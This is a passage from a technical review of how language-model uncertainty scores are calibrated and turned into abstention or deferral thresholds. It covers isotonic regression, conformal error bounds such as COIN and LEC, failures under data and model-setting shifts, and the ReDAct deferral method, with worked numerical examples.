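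On MedicalQA, the hardest test, the models answered only 17% to 23% of questions correctly, and every TCE was at least 0.196. Some of these values arise because Phillips and colleagues use the model's overall error rate when no answer passes the threshold. A system that returns nothing, and so makes no errors, therefore gets a very poor TCE. TCE also penalizes an error rate of 5% as much as one of 15% when the target is 10%, although only the 15% rate exceeds the limit.

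Small differences in TCE mean little here, because each test set has only about 150 questions. If a threshold accepts answers to 60 of them and the true error rate is exactly the 10% target, the observed rate will still differ from the target by about three percentage points on average. The TCE values for Ministral on TriviaQA, all between 0.029 and 0.036, are about as low as a test of this size can show. Phillips and colleagues say that their findings may not carry over to long answers or larger models, and that the probe needs labelled data. They also don't claim that a threshold chosen this way is guaranteed to keep to its target.

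### Turning a score into expected quality

A user who sees an uncertainty score of 1.34 can't tell how likely the answer is to be right. Calibration replaces the score with an estimate of the answer's expected quality, based on the measured quality of answers with similar scores in a calibration set.

Vashurin and colleagues compare two ways of converting uncertainty scores into confidence in LM-Polygraph. The simpler one divides the calibration answers into bins by uncertainty and uses each bin's average quality as the confidence for answers that fall in it. Suppose five bins, from least to most uncertain, have average accuracies of 0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20. An answer in the third bin would then get a higher confidence than one in the second, which reverses their order in the original ranking.

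Isotonic regression avoids such reversals by never letting confidence rise as uncertainty rises. In the example, it merges the second and third bins, which are in the wrong order, and gives both a confidence of 0.75 if they are the same size. Vashurin and colleagues use a variant that joins the resulting levels with sloping lines, so answers within a merged group mostly keep their order too. Both methods estimated AlignScore more accurately than rescaling the uncertainty scores to between 0 and 1. Isotonic regression also left PRR almost unchanged, as expected of a method that preserves the order.

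Calibration can't repair a weak ranking. If right and wrong answers share a semantic entropy of zero, calibration gives them all the same confidence, perhaps 90%. That figure is accurate for the group, but it doesn't show which tenth of the answers is wrong. When Seifi and colleagues applied isotonic regression to their uncertainty scores, the average calibration error was between 0.11 and 0.13 for every method, and always predicting the model's overall error rate did just as well.

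Calibrated confidence lets users set a threshold for single answers as well as for the whole set. Three accepted answers with confidences of 99%, 97% and 90% have an expected error rate of 4.7%, so together they meet a 5% target. A user who needs each answer to have at most a 5% chance of being wrong would still have to reject the third.

### Bounding the error rate

Conformal methods use a calibration set to give a formal guarantee about new data. The guarantee holds even if the model or its uncertainty score is poor, though a poor score makes the system withhold more answers. Different methods guarantee different things, and only some limit the error rate among accepted answers.

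Conformal prediction, in its original form, returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This helps with multiple-choice questions, but a set of four options doesn't tell the user which one is right. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that instead limits the probability that the system both answers and is wrong. If that limit is 5% and the system answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong.

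Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, limit the error rate among accepted answers directly. For each threshold, they compute a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson bound:

upper bound = the (1 − δ) quantile of a Beta(w + 1, m − w) distribution

where *m* is the number of accepted calibration answers, *w* the number of errors among them and δ the accepted risk that the bound is too low. They then choose the largest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. With δ = 5%, 10 errors in 200 accepted answers give a bound of 8.3%, so this threshold fails a 5% target. It would pass with at most four errors. Even with no errors at all, it would have to accept at least 59 calibration answers to pass.

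Each bound is valid for a threshold fixed in advance, so searching many thresholds on the same data weakens it. An operator can instead use separate data to choose a short list of thresholds, then divide the 5% risk among them. With 20 thresholds, each gets a δ of 0.25%.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that searching for a threshold can break a method's guarantee on the error rate. They examine LEC, an earlier method that keeps a running total as the threshold rises. With a target error rate of 20%, each accepted right answer lowers the total by 0.2 and each accepted wrong one raises it by 0.8. LEC picks the largest threshold at which the total is −1 or less. Because the total can go up and down, a lucky run of right answers can bring it down to −1 at a threshold that is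 too permissive. They disprove the guarantee with an artificial example of 25 calibration answers, in which they calculate that LEC's true error rate is 20.8%, slightly above the target, even though new questions come from exactly the same source as the calibration questions.

Their own method first uses separate data to find a strict threshold that is safe by some margin. It then lets the final calibration set loosen that threshold by a limited number of answers. They tested it with four Qwen models and a target of 20%. Two of the models show how much coverage the guarantee costs:

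| Dataset and model | Accepted by LEC | Error rate | Accepted by the new method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 99.8% | 19.4% | 67.2% | 8.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |

On both datasets, the uncertainty scores had AUROCs between about 0.79 and 0.85 for all four models. Yet the new method accepted 61% to 78% of answers on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and only 0.4% to 39% on TriviaQA. A more likely reason for this gap is the models' accuracy, because ranking quality was too similar to explain it. The larger Qwen2.5 model answered about 84% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, so it met the target error rate without withholding any answers. On TriviaQA, the models had little margin for accepting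 wrong answers.

The new method's error rates are far below 20%, so it withholds many answers that the operator could have returned. An older approach, Learn then Test, accepted more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons. Learn then Test also limits, with high probability, the error rate at the threshold the operator uses. The new method limits an average over possible final calibration sets, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold whose error rate is too high.

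### When new questions differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that the calibration answers and the new answers come from the same source, so shuffling them together would make no difference. A change in the mix of questions breaks this assumption. Suppose half of the accepted calibration answers are to easy questions and have a 2% error rate, while the other half are to hard questions and have an 8% error rate. The overall error rate is 5%, but it rises to 8% if users start asking only hard questions.

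Changes in the mix of data affect calibration to varying degrees. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested hallucination detection under various such changes. Standard conformal calibration still caught roughly the intended share of hallucinations, but its results varied more than those of a method that adapts to the mix.

The error rate can also miss its target when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight small models at one temperature and level of numerical precision, then ran them at another. Operators often lower the precision to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the prediction sets should have contained the right option 90% of the time. They contained it 90.2% of the time when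 the settings matched, but only 63.9% on average when the settings differed, and 50.8% in the worst case.

Suppose again that a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. A prediction set that includes every option with a probability of at least 0.25 contains the first two at temperature 1 but only the first at 0.5, so it would miss the right answer if that were the second option. Selective generation has the same weakness. A system that accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.7 would reject the first option at temperature 1 and accept it at 0.5, although it is no more likely to be right. Doula and Mühlhäuser measured the coverage of prediction sets, so their figures don't show how much the error rate among accepted answers would rise. They also found that some mismatches did little harm or even made the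 sets contain the right option more often than intended.

Changing the model has similar consequences. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studies a method that removes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest should meet a factuality target. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test answers from Qwen3 4B, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Including enough false claims in the calibration data brought factuality back to the target, but the method then removed every claim from many more answers.

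An operator should set the threshold with the exact model, prompt, temperature and precision that the system will use, and set it again when any of these changes. Calibration can't account for later changes in what users ask, but periodically checking a random sample of accepted answers would reveal them. If the error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 errors instead of 10.

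### Deferring to a larger model

If a system passes its most uncertain questions to a larger model instead of abstaining, the threshold determines cost as well as errors. The system's overall error rate then includes the larger model's mistakes. If a small model answers 70% of questions with a 5% error rate, and the larger model answers the remaining, harder questions with a 20% error rate, the overall error rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%.

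*ReDAct* applies deferral to agents, which use a language model to choose one action after another. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a small model proposes each action. If the proposal's uncertainty score is above a threshold, a large model decides instead. The researchers chose the threshold on 100 calibration episodes so that the large model would make about five decisions per episode. They needed no correctness labels because they were fixing the number of large-model decisions, not an error rate.

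They did use labels to decide which text to score. A language model judged 2,411 steps, and perplexity separated good steps from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.68 when computed on the short action and 0.62 on the reasoning before it.

With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the results on 400 episodes were:

| System | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68% | $9 |
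| Random deferral | 77% | $14 |
| Deferral by perplexity | 81% | $16 |
| Large model alone | 78% | $45 |

Using perplexity to choose about 15% of the steps to defer to the large model matched that model at little more than a third of the cost. However, random deferral produced most of the improvement over the small model. Perplexity added about four percentage points, which is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference if the two results are treated as independent. Perplexity also did better than random deferral with the other model pairs and in a second environment, which strengthens the case for it.

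Deferral also changes the data the threshold depends on. *ReDAct* set its threshold using episodes in which the small model made every decision. Once the large model steps in, the agent reaches different situations, which changes the small model's later scores. This made the number of calls to the large model differ slightly from the planned five. *ReDAct* suggests recalibrating with deferral switched on and adjusting the threshold until the average number of calls matches the target.
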